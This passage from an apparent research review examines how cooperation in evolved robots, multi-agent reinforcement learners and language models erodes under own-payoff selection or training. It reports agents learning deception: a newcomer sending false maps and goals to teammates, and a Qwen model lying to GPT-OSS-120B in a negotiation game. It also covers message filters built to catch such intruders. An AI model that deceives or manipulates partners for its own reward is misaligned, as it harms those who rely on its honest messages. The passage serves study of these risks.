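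In a variant of the model where people only sometimes see which AI their partner uses, adoption of the moral AI stops earlier, and at least as many conditional cooperators remain as in the basic model. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, it can become more attractive and stay in use for longer, which gives selection more time to remove conditional cooperators. A slightly unreliable constraint can therefore damage the preferences that sustain it more than a perfect one would.

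The result changes if people can refuse to deal with a partner after seeing which AI that partner uses. In one equilibrium, selfish people and conditional cooperators both adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. Both types earn the same, so selection no longer disfavours conditional cooperators. But refusal also allows other equilibria that still favour selfish people, including some at population shares where nobody would adopt the moral AI in the basic model.

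All of this depends on people being able to verify the constraint. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, each agent publishes a card that lists its provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu point out that this card doesn't yet certify how the agent will behave.

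## Robots that evolved to hide where the food was

In most of the economic models, a preference can change without affecting anything else about the agent, but a robot's behaviour depends on many connections and on a body that can help other robots by accident. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied simulated robots with blue lamps. At first the lamps lit at random, but robots crowded around the food, and their combined glow showed others where it was. Within about fifty generations, the robots had evolved to keep their lamps mostly dark near the food.

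### The arena and the lamps

The arena measured 3 metres by 3 metres, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. In a trial of 1,200 time steps, a robot gained 1 point for each step at the food and lost 1 for each step at the poison. Ten robots shared the arena, but only eight could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away.

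Each robot had two tracks, a 360-degree camera, floor sensors and a ring that could light up blue without penalty. Its neural network connected 11 inputs directly to 3 outputs, one for each track and one for the ring. One gene set each of the 33 connection weights.

The program evolved 100 groups of ten robots for 500 generations, and repeated the process 20 times. In each generation, it ranked all 1,000 robots by their own points, bred the next generation from the best 200, and assigned the offspring to groups at random. Relatedness within groups was therefore 0, and robots earned no points for helping. Selection could change the 11 weights that controlled the lamp, but it couldn't remove the lamp or stop other robots from seeing it.

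### From crowding to darkness

The first generation had random weights, so the lamps were on about half the time everywhere in the arena. Once robots evolved to find food and stay there, the light began to indicate where the food was. Suppose eight robots are feeding and two are still searching. On average, four lamps are then lit in about 2% of the floor, and only one in the rest. A robot that drives towards the most blue light will probably find the food sooner, so selection favours robots that do this.

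Mitri and colleagues checked this step in a separate experiment, with every lamp set to light at random half the time. The robots were reliably attracted to blue light after generation 9 and remained so.

But the followers lowered the score of whichever robot emitted the light. A newcomer can push a feeding robot away, and that robot loses a point for each step it spends away from the food. A robot that turns off its light while feeding attracts fewer competitors and can still use other robots' lights to find food, so it scores higher and leaves more copies.

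When the lamp's behaviour could evolve, the information that blue light gave about the food's direction peaked at only 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, in generation 16, then fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots lit their lamps less often near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, they lit them only 13% of the time near food, down from about 50% at the start.

### Why some light remained

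The robots varied widely around that average. About 61% never lit their lamps near food, and 11% did so more than half the time. The amount of information had leveled off by about generation 100 at the latest, so the remaining light was not just a result of ending the experiment too early.

Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between how often feeding robots light their lamps and how strongly other robots follow the light. A lit lamp lowers a robot's score only if it attracts competitors. As more robots keep their lamps off while feeding, blue light becomes a poorer guide to food, and selection for following it weakens. Each remaining light then attracts fewer competitors, so keeping a lamp off helps less. Eventually mutation restores lit lamps as fast as selection removes them. Mutations were frequent enough to do this, since about 59% of offspring had a change in at least one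 of the 11 lamp weights.

The direct evidence for this feedback is fairly weak. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

A further test reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. If selection against producing light near food had stayed equally strong, that light should eventually have fallen by roughly the same factor. It fell by only a third, to 8%, although fewer mutations also meant less variation for selection to act on. The information the light gave about the food's location didn't fall significantly, because robots with fewer mutations foraged better and crowded more densely around the food.

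This partial survival gives little reason to hope that built-in cooperation will last. The signal persisted only after it became much less useful to the other robots, and therefore much less harmful to the robot that emitted it.

### Relatives and group scores

In an earlier experiment in nearly the same arena, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues varied both relatedness and the unit of selection (*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, 2007). They formed groups of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the program bred from either the best individuals or the best groups. In three of the four combinations, robots with working lamps did better than robots whose lamps were disabled.

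The exception was unrelated robots selected individually, which did worse with lamps than without. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs robots were attracted to the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction had evolved earlier, when blue light still indicated food. Unrelated robots selected by their group's score did evolve useful signals. Wang and colleagues later found a similar benefit from shared reward networks in Cleanup.

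*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) added intermediate levels of relatedness. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their light indicated the food and the better they performed. Light from unrelated robots was less reliable than light from a control population that couldn't see blue. Hiding the food gave the control robots no advantage, because none of them could follow the light.

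The total time that robots kept their lamps lit did not correlate significantly with relatedness, so an observer who only counted signals would have missed the loss of helping.

### Sharing food at a set cost

In the lamp experiments, how much a robot lost by helping depended on how much the robots got in one another's way. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set this loss themselves in the food-sharing simulation described in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Boing Boing reported on this simulation.

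Eight small wheeled robots pushed eight food items towards a white wall. Their networks again had 33 weights, and one output determined whether a robot kept or shared each item it delivered. A robot that kept an item received c points. If it shared the item, it received nothing and the other seven split b points equally. Each robot left copies in proportion to its own points, including those from items others had shared.

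Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. For example, in a group of seven clones and one outsider, when a clone shares, six of the seven robots that benefit are also clones. Averaged over all eight robots, relatedness is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations for each combination, again for 500 generations.

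In every case, the switch from selfishness to sharing occurred at r = c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Sharing rose to nearly 100% when r was above c/b and fell to nearly zero when r was below it. Unrelated robots almost stopped sharing even when an item was worth a hundred times as much to the others as to the robot that gave it away.

In the four combinations where r equalled c/b, selection favoured neither behaviour. Average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half, but individual populations drifted apart, and the variation between them was more than ten times as large as in the other combinations.

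The close fit is partly a result of the design. Costs and benefits simply added up, so the value of sharing an item didn't depend on how often others shared. It was less obvious that the rule would still work when single mutations could have large effects on several behaviours at once. In one treatment where sharing had evolved, 432 of about 3,850 tested mutations changed how much a robot shared, and 189 of those also changed how well it foraged. (The paper's text gives this overlap as 4.91%, but that is its share of all the mutations tested.)

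Sharing was therefore partly tied to foraging, which is essential for a robot. But the other 243 mutations changed sharing without a detectable effect on foraging, so selection could remove sharing while preserving foraging.

Cooperation can also last because there is no selfish alternative. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots that pushed two kinds of token. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned every group member 1 point, while a small one earned 1 point for the robot that pushed it. When both kinds were available, unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while clones mainly pushed large ones. When the arena contained only large tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate in all 20 runs.

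### When the cost depends on how many others help

The robots in both main experiments began with random networks, so they initially helped about half the time. Among unrelated robots, sharing almost disappeared, but some light remained near the food. This is probably because a robot always loses c when it gives away an item, but loses little by lighting its lamp once the others stop following the light.

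A third experiment had the opposite pattern, in which robots lost more by helping as helping became rarer. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) simulated pairs of foraging robots that occasionally got stuck. A robot could free its stuck partner five times faster than the partner could free itself, but lost foraging time by doing so. When they evolved robots from random networks, helping became common only if each robot was paired with its own clone.

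They also tested whether established helping would last. They bred a robot that foraged well and always helped, started ten populations from it, and paired unrelated robots for 1,000 generations. Selection depended only on the food each robot collected. Helping declined rapidly in all ten populations. This resembles the change-of-unit experiment proposed for Cleanup, although these robots had no separate reward module that selection could alter or bypass.

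| Behaviour among unrelated robots | Cost when most others help | Cost when few others help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting the lamp near food | Higher, because others follow | Close to zero | Fell from about 50% to 13% |
| Sharing a food item | c points | c points | Fell close to zero |
| Freeing a stuck partner | 7 points | 20 points | Declined rapidly |

André and Nolfi's payoffs show how such a decline would proceed. Two helpers collect 198 points each, but a selfish robot with a helpful partner collects 205. In a population of selfish robots, which collect 152 each, a lone helper gets only 132. If these payoffs alone determined reproduction, helpers would fall from 99% of the population to 50% in about 100 generations, and then to 1% in only about 40 more.

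Signals that take energy to send can also disappear. In *Emergence of Swarming Behavior*, a 2016 simulation, agents had evolved to signal to one another and cluster together. The researchers silenced five of them by setting the weights on their signal output to zero. The silent agents took over the population, and both the signals and the clustering disappeared. These signals used energy even when no agent responded to them, unlike Mitri and colleagues' lamps.

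### Reciprocity that evolution rarely finds

André and Nolfi also gave some robots a memory of how often their partner had helped. In principle, a robot could use this memory to help only helpful partners and so recover what it gave up by helping. But populations that started from random networks did not evolve to do this, even after 2,000 generations.

The researchers then bred a robot that did reciprocate. It scored better than selfish robots once reciprocators made up about 27% of the population. But even the reciprocating robot they found that was closest to a selfish one differed from it in 15 connection weights. Robots with only some of those changes did badly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they foraged less, and others collided with them and couldn't get away.

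When the researchers added about one fully formed reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted and robots helped one another fairly often. Selection may therefore be able to maintain complete reciprocity that a designer builds in, even if it is unlikely to produce it. This is weaker evidence than a population that kept reciprocating by itself, because the researchers kept adding new reciprocators.

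Relatedness doesn't guarantee that cooperation will arise either. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, another 2016 study, used a stag hunt, in which robots had to cooperate to catch the better prey. Even when every robot hunted with its own clone, populations that started with the easier prey switched to cooperation in only 4 of 30 runs.

### What small robots leave out

In the lamp experiments, a separate set of weights controlled the lamp, so selection could darken it without changing how the robot drove. Cooperation might be harder to remove from a large network whose parameters each affect many behaviours. The robots also couldn't direct their signals at particular individuals, so they couldn't use them to reward a helpful one. With individual selection, relatedness was the main way to offset the disadvantage of sending a useful signal.

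One group of researchers ran all the lamp and food-sharing experiments. André and Nolfi independently found support for the effect of relatedness, but nobody outside the original group appears to have replicated the finding that suppression stops partway. The networks evolved in simulation, but Floreano and colleagues transferred evolved networks to real robots, which behaved the same way.

Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, argues that experiments like these model artificial selection, which is more like animal breeding than natural evolution. He also points out that their arenas are usually simple and static, and that the robots change little compared with real species. For AI training, the artificial selection matters less than the simplicity, because developers also choose how AI agents are scored. A richer environment could offer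 both new ways to exploit cooperation and new ways to reward it.

The robots' connection weights also stayed fixed throughout their lives. A robot that followed a misleading light couldn't learn to ignore it, so the response could change only over generations. Agents that learn to communicate by gradient descent can change both what they signal and how they respond within a single training run.

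## Neural teams with one self-interested member

Gradient descent can shape messages more directly when the channel between agents is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a message causes a small, calculable change in what the receiver does. Suppose a simulated car near a junction receives the number 0.2 from a car it can't see, and a message of 0.5 would have made it more likely to brake in time. The training algorithm traces this effect back through the channel to the sender's weights and adjusts them so that the number is higher next time. The sender's messages become more useful to the receiver, although no designer specified what the numbers should mean.

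Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, used such a channel in CommNet, a network for teams that cooperate fully. Each agent has an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed, and takes in the average of the other agents' states. Every agent gets the same reward, so the team is effectively one large network with one score. In a traffic task, cars that couldn't see one another at all still got through a junction without a collision 90% of the time. (Language-model agents usually exchange text, which isn't differentiable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rough equivalent, in which training favours messages that improve performance on the task.)

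When every agent receives the team's reward, none gains by hiding or distorting information, but this changes once one member has its own reward.

### A newcomer trained on its own reward

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid in which 40% of the cells are obstacles, and an agent earns 1 point for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In the split coverage task, agents earn points only in the right half of the grid, which they have to enter through a single gap. In the path-planning task, sixteen agents move around a small warehouse. Each earns 1 point for every step it spends at its own goal, and two agents can't occupy the same cell. Agents see only their surroundings and exchange messages with others in range.

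Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained each team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. They then replaced one agent with a newcomer, froze the others, and trained the newcomer on its own reward alone. Gradients still passed through the communication channel, so the algorithm could compute how each message changed the other agents' actions and whether those actions increased the newcomer's reward, but it updated only the newcomer's weights. The same mechanism that had made messages useful to the receiver now trained the newcomer to send messages that increased its own reward.

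For comparison, they also trained a newcomer that couldn't send messages to the team. In a third experiment, they let the other agents resume training with the newcomer present. The table gives average points per agent.

| Task | Agents | Newcomer can't send | Newcomer sends | After the others retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Others | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Newcomer | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
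| Split coverage | Others | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage | Newcomer | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Others | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning | Newcomer | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the newcomer's score by 112% to 229%. It lowered the others' scores by 22% in the coverage task, 27% in split coverage and 68% in path planning. (The paper also reports averages of 67.1 and 52.9 for all-cooperative teams in the two coverage tasks. Multiplied by six agents, these exceed the number of free cells, so the newcomer that can't send is the safer comparison.)

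In the coverage tasks, the messages mostly redistributed points, because the tests lasted long enough for a team to visit nearly every cell. In path planning, they raised the newcomer's score by 20 points but lowered the combined score of the other fifteen agents by nearly 290.

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from its messages. When they applied this network to the newcomer's messages, it produced a false map of where the newcomer had been or, in path planning, a false goal. The receivers' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered also became wrong.

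The newcomer's training did not reward it for harming the others. Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that such agents "are simply programmed to disregard other agents' rewards". They also ran a control in which the newcomer and the others had separate halves of the grid, so they could still communicate but no longer competed for cells. The newcomer's messages then made no difference to either side's score, so false messages appeared only when they benefited the newcomer.

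This is a clear case of an optimizer bypassing a cooperative structure. The false messages worked because the channel remained after training and the other agents still used it exactly as before.

### When the others can respond

Once the cooperative agents resumed training, they recovered most or all of the performance they had lost because of the newcomer's messages. The newcomer then earned less than it had when it couldn't send messages at all. But each side trained while the other stayed fixed, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both at once to future work. The outcome may therefore depend on which side trained last. A deployed team that is no longer retrained wouldn't have this defence.

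In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tried a defence that needs no experience with a particular intruder. Nearby agents see overlapping parts of the grid, so their honest messages should be consistent. Each receiver uses the other messages and the senders' positions to estimate how plausible a message is, and gives less weight to implausible ones.

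A self-interested agent trained without knowledge of the filter covered 430% as much area as the average cooperator when the filter was off, and only 82% as much when it was on. An agent trained against the filter still covered 238% as much. The cost to the team shows up in its speed:

| Team of six | Area covered in the first 58 steps |
|---|---|
| All cooperative, filter on | 70% |
| One intruder, filter off | 45% |
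| One intruder unaware of the filter, filter on | 65% |
| One intruder trained against the filter, filter on | 57% |

Without the filter, the team did no better than agents that moved at random and did not communicate. The filter did little to block messages from the intruder trained against it, since that agent covered 269% as much as a cooperator even with the filter off. The filter helped mainly because the intruder had to keep its messages plausible, which limited how misleading they could be. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter that leaves honest teams unharmed can catch every intruder, because a capable intruder can make its messages arbitrarily similar to honest ones.

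A cruder filter, which took the median of incoming messages instead of their sum, also discarded most of the useful information. An all-cooperative team using it covered only 51% of the area in the same time.

### A channel that the sender can close

The newcomer's only choice was what to send. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, gave agents the option of sending nothing. Their network, IC3Net, adds a gate to each agent in a CommNet-like team. At every step the gate outputs 1 or 0, and

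input from the others = average of (gate × internal state) over the other agents

before a further learned transformation. Each agent has its own reward, and training makes a gate setting more likely when the agent earned more than expected after using it.

Singh and colleagues examined the gates in a game where predators with limited vision search a grid for stationary prey. A predator loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey. After that, it earns 0.05 × n per step in the cooperative version, 0.05 in the mixed version, and 0.05 ÷ n in the competitive version, where n is the number of predators on the prey.

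The competitive version creates a social dilemma much like the donation game. A predator alone on the prey earns 0.05 per step, while one still searching loses 0.05. If the second joins the first, each earns 0.025, which leaves the first 0.025 worse off and the second 0.075 better off. Revealing the prey's position therefore gives the other predator three times what the sender loses.

The predators used their gates in line with these incentives. Cooperative predators kept them open almost all the time. Competitive predators rarely opened them, and mainly before reaching the prey, when sharing information could still speed up their own search. They stopped sending once they reached the prey. Singh and colleagues found similar results in a search task in the video game StarCraft.

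They also trained the prey as an agent, which earned 0.05 points per step until a predator caught it. In every version, it learned to keep its gate closed. This took longest in the cooperative version, probably because the prey shared its network weights with predators that were learning to send constantly.

It's less clear why IC3Net's agents fell silent while Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer sent false messages. This is probably because different rewards shaped the messages. In IC3Net, gradients from the receiver's reward flow back through the channel into weights that all agents share, so training keeps pushing message content towards what is useful to the receiver. The sender's own reward controls the gate. The newcomer had separate weights, and its own reward shaped everything it sent.

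### Would forcing the channel open help?

A designer might try to prevent silence by removing the gate. Singh and colleagues compared gated and ungated teams in the mixed version, with ten predators on a grid of 20 by 20 cells:

| Team | Rewards | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | Individual | 75.0 |
| CommNet, always open | Team average | 76.5 |
| IC3Net, gated | Individual | 52.4 |
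| IC3Net with every gate fixed open | Individual | 50.2 |

IC3Net's advantage over CommNet came from its individual rewards rather than its gates, since the team did at least as well with the gates fixed open. However, a predator in the mixed version neither gains nor loses when others find the prey, so the comparison can't show what agents do when an open channel helps their rivals.

The result is also uncertain. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, repeated the mixed experiment and got about 75 steps from IC3Net in all five runs, no better than the original team without communication. Kaman blames unreported tuning in the original work. The rate at which IC3Net's agents communicated also fluctuated throughout training in his runs, so learned gates may not settle into a stable pattern. He didn't test the competitive version, so his results don't contradict the finding that agents stop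 communicating when they reach the prey.

Kaman replaced the learned gate with a fixed rule. An agent sends a message to another only if their estimates of the situation differ by more than a set threshold. With the best threshold, teams on the large grid succeeded in 42% of episodes, compared with 31% for IC3Net. Training can't change this rule, but it does change the estimates, so an agent that gained by staying silent could learn estimates that rarely differ enough from the others' for it to send a message.

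An open channel doesn't necessarily carry information. CommNet has no gates, yet Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many of its messages in the traffic task were close to zero. Fixing a gate open forces an agent to send messages, but training can still change their content.

Training an agent on its own payoff can thus undermine a cooperative channel in two ways. If the agent can close the channel, it may do so whenever its information would help a rival, much as the evolved robots kept their lamps dark near food. If the channel stays open and the agent's own reward shapes its messages, it may use them to manipulate the others. Silence is less damaging than manipulation. In all three of Blumenkamp and Prorok's tasks, the cooperative agents did better with a newcomer that couldn't send messages than with one that could. A designer who forces a channel open to stop agents from withholding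 information may therefore make things worse by enabling manipulation.

### Free-riding on a fair team

A self-interested agent can exploit teammates trained to give way, even without sending any messages. Some designers train teams to be fair, so that agents hold back when another member has less. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) studied what happens when one member of such a team takes whatever it can.

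In his main game, six agents compete for one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. Each agent either claims the unit or yields. A lone claimer gets all of it, so a free-rider takes the whole unit when everyone else yields. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent with the least so far. If m agents claim at once, a fraction c is wasted and each claimer gets (1 − c)/m.

A poor agent that contests a lone free-rider gets (1 − c)/2 instead of nothing, and the free-rider's share falls from 1 to the same amount. The poor agent therefore gains immediately by contesting whenever c is below 1. At c = 0.5, each gets a quarter of the unit and half is lost. At c = 1, contesting only destroys the resource.

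Savcı measured exploitation by dividing the free-rider's share of everything handed out by its fair share of one sixth. A value of 1 is fair, and 6 means the free-rider took everything. One standard method for training fair teams produced agents that always yielded, and the free-rider reached 6 at every level of waste tested. Another produced agents that always claimed. They couldn't be exploited, but at c = 0.9 they wasted 90% of the resource even with no free-rider present.

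In Savcı's own policy, each agent uses attention to weigh information about every other agent when choosing an action. The agents see how much each member has collected and how often it has claimed. They learn to take turns when everyone cooperates and to contest when someone claims too often. Their training score rewards a high average among the cooperators and small differences between them. Savcı trained them against a growing collection of free-riders, each of which had learned to exploit an earlier version of the team.

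Without a free-rider, these teams used about 98% or more of the resource. He then froze them and tested them against two opponents: a new free-rider trained to exploit them and a simple program that always claims.

| Waste c | Contester gets | Exploitation by a trained free-rider | Exploitation by constant claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
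| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

In the settings Savcı examined, the trained free-rider learned to claim almost nothing for the first three quarters of the episode. It then claimed in about 65% of the remaining steps, when the others had little time left to respond. Unlike the trained free-rider, the program that always claims can't be deterred, and at high c the cooperators recover very little by contesting it.

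The defence also weakens in larger teams. When Savcı put the policy into teams of 24 without retraining it, a lone free-rider reached 8.8 times its fair share at c = 0.9. One agent among many has little effect on the averages that the policy relies on, so the others respond late. The defence also weakens if the richest claimer wins the whole contested unit. A poor agent then gains nothing by contesting, and exploitation in the team of six rises to about 5.5.

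A much simpler defence worked at c = 1, where contesting returns nothing. Hand-written rules that retaliate against agents with a high claim rate limited learning free-riders to exactly their fair share, without reducing efficiency. Retaliation was certain enough that the free-riders stopped claiming out of turn. Savcı cautions that these rules rely on a threshold tuned to a known opponent, and that permanent retaliation would waste resources at lower values of c.

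Free-riders still gained slightly against the attention policy, which matters for the sceptical argument. A member of a fully cooperative team collects about 17 units per episode. Combining Savcı's exploitation and efficiency figures gives between 19 and 21 for a trained free-rider, compared with 100 in a team that always yields. The policy removes most of the gain from defecting, but selection on individual scores would still favour the first free-riders. Their advantage might shrink as they spread, because in a related test, groups of two or three free-riders got little more than their fair share.

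## Cooperative language models trained on their own payoff

Savcı's teams learned to cooperate in the same game he then tested them on. Large language models pick up a tendency to cooperate before they enter the game, by absorbing human norms from their training text and from later tuning to follow instructions. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) put several of these models into social dilemmas and trained each one using its own score as the reward. After this training, every model played greedily in every game.

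### Three games

The first game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt doesn't name the game and labels the choices A and B, so that a model can't just repeat what it has read about prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both choose A, the cooperative choice, and 1 point if both choose B. If only one player chooses B, that player gets 5 points and the other gets 0.

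In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players see all the values. They propose at the same time how many of each item to keep, and if the proposals for an item add up to more than ten, the program divides that item in proportion to the proposals. Suppose a hat is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, a book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a ball is worth 1 to both. If each takes all of their favourite item and they split the balls equally, each gets 105 points. If both ask for everything, each gets 60.

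The third game, Trust and Split, adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player holds a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see, and the hands determine who values the coins more. The players each send one message before making their proposals. The program reveals the hands after the round, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it later.

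| Points per round | Two cooperators | Two greedy players | Greedy player / cooperator | Qwen-2.5-7B after own-payoff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 / 0 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 / 68.3 | 83.5 |
| Trust and Split | 49.9 | 27.5 | 50.6 / 17.5 | 29.0 |

Simple programs can play the first two games, but Trust and Split needs players that can talk. For that game, Piche and colleagues trained the cooperators on the sum of both players' points and the greedy players on only their own points.

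### What own-payoff training did

In the training method, multi-agent GRPO, the models play groups of games that start from the same random set-up, for example with the same item values. The algorithm compares a player's points in one game with the average for the other games in the group. It makes the player's words in that game more likely if the player scored above that average, and less likely if the player scored below it. Alice and Bob were two copies of the same model, and the algorithm used only each copy's own points to adjust the probability of its words.

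Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less than their partner did. In Trust and Split, they honestly told each other which hand they held, then each proposed to keep all the coins. Honesty did not lower their payoff there, because a partner that asks for everything will do so whatever message it receives.

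In another experiment, a model learned to lie when lying raised its payoff. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The smaller model did badly for about 50 training steps, then began to win by a growing margin. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in the example the paper shows, it reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the claim was a lie. The result is an average over three seeds (independent runs with different random numbers). In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the same pattern appeared after about 150 steps. As in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment with a newcomer, the exploited agents were frozen, so they could not learn from being cheated.

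Two copies of one model exploit each other, although cloned robots cooperated readily, because GRPO treats the other copy's choice as given. Suppose each copy chooses A half the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If only one copy becomes slightly more likely to choose A, its payoff falls at a rate of 1.5 points per unit of probability. But the copies share their weights, so an update changes both, and if both become more likely to choose A, each one's payoff rises at a rate of 2. GRPO uses only the first rate, so it makes A less likely. Relatedness can therefore protect cooperation under selection that copies whole agents and still fail to protect it under this kind of gradient step.

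### How cooperative were the models to begin with?

The prisoner's dilemma runs started above the greedy level of 1 point and fell to it. The higher starting score is weak evidence that the models initially tended to cooperate, because two players choosing between A and B at random average 2.25 points. The neutral labels may also have weakened any such tendency, since a model had to work out from the payoffs which choice was cooperative.

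In the other two games, the models cooperated even less to begin with. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went directly to greedy play, while the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level before falling back. In a separate set of three Trust and Split runs, training stalled and left Qwen-2.5-7B close to its untrained behaviour. Those runs averaged 27.0 points, slightly less than two greedy players get.

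The prompt in Split No-Comm also encouraged greed by telling each player to "maximize your total points over the whole game". A model that claims everything is partly following instructions, although over ten rounds two players would each score far more by taking turns to give way than by both claiming everything.

The training also did little to preserve the model's original behaviour. The training objective can include a penalty for departing from that behaviour, but the penalty's coefficient was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.001 in the other two games. Piche and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 0.1% of the total. This resembles Finzi and colleagues' setup, in which a free path runs beside a constrained one. Whatever made the original model cooperative was still there after training, and deleting the added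 weights would have restored the original behaviour.

The experiment is good evidence that own-payoff training overrides a weak soft prior with almost no penalty behind it. On the prior-odds account, a weak tendency should also disappear soonest. A strong tendency that designers had deliberately trained in and backed with a heavy penalty might last much longer. The result has little bearing on linked states, shields or other cooperative structures, because the cooperation in these models came from earlier training rather than their architecture.

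Piche and colleagues trained Trust and Split cooperators on the joint score, and these agents earned almost the maximum with each other. Continuing to train them on each agent's own points would have been a harder test, and a language-model version of the change-of-unit experiment, but the researchers used them only as opponents.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested cooperation in several language models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with the option of joining a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Each player had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 on average and never free-rode, which the paper defines as contributing 5 or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini free-rode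 69% of the time. This comparison can't show that learning to reason removed a cooperative tendency, because the finished models differ in many ways and the study didn't train them on the game. Within one reasoning model, o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as the researchers increased its reasoning effort.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Ten rounds are enough for players to reward cooperation and punish greed, so mutual cooperation was a stable outcome as well as mutual greed. Models trained on their own payoff didn't reach cooperation because each copy learned as if its partner would never change. Opponent shaping doesn't make that assumption, and it is the clearest example of cooperation built into a learning rule.

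An ordinary learner, often called a naive learner, adjusts its own weights θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with the partner's weights θ₂ held fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule called LOLA that raises a different quantity:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step, which it takes to increase its own payoff. That payoff depends on how the LOLA agent plays. If the agent cooperates when the partner does, the partner's next step will move it towards cooperating, and LOLA counts the benefit of that step in advance.

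Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, where two cooperators get −1 each per round and two defectors get −2 each. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Most of the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

LOLA needs second derivatives, and Piche and colleagues note that the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for a language model. It also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped, and proposes a version with consistent assumptions. *LOQA* (2024) dropped the simulated learning step. It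 assumes that the partner chooses an action more often when it expects to earn more from it, so an agent can influence its partner by changing what the partner's actions earn.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a small change in the ordinary update. Reinforcement learning makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the player could have expected, including in later rounds. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage with

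credit = A₁ + βγ × P × A₂

A₁ is the agent's own advantage in the current round, and it is the only one of these terms that naive learning uses. A₂ is the partner's advantage in the same round. P is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with older rounds discounted more heavily by a factor γ just below 1. P is positive if the interaction has gone better than expected for the agent so far. β sets the strength of the extra term, and setting it to 0 gives own-payoff training.

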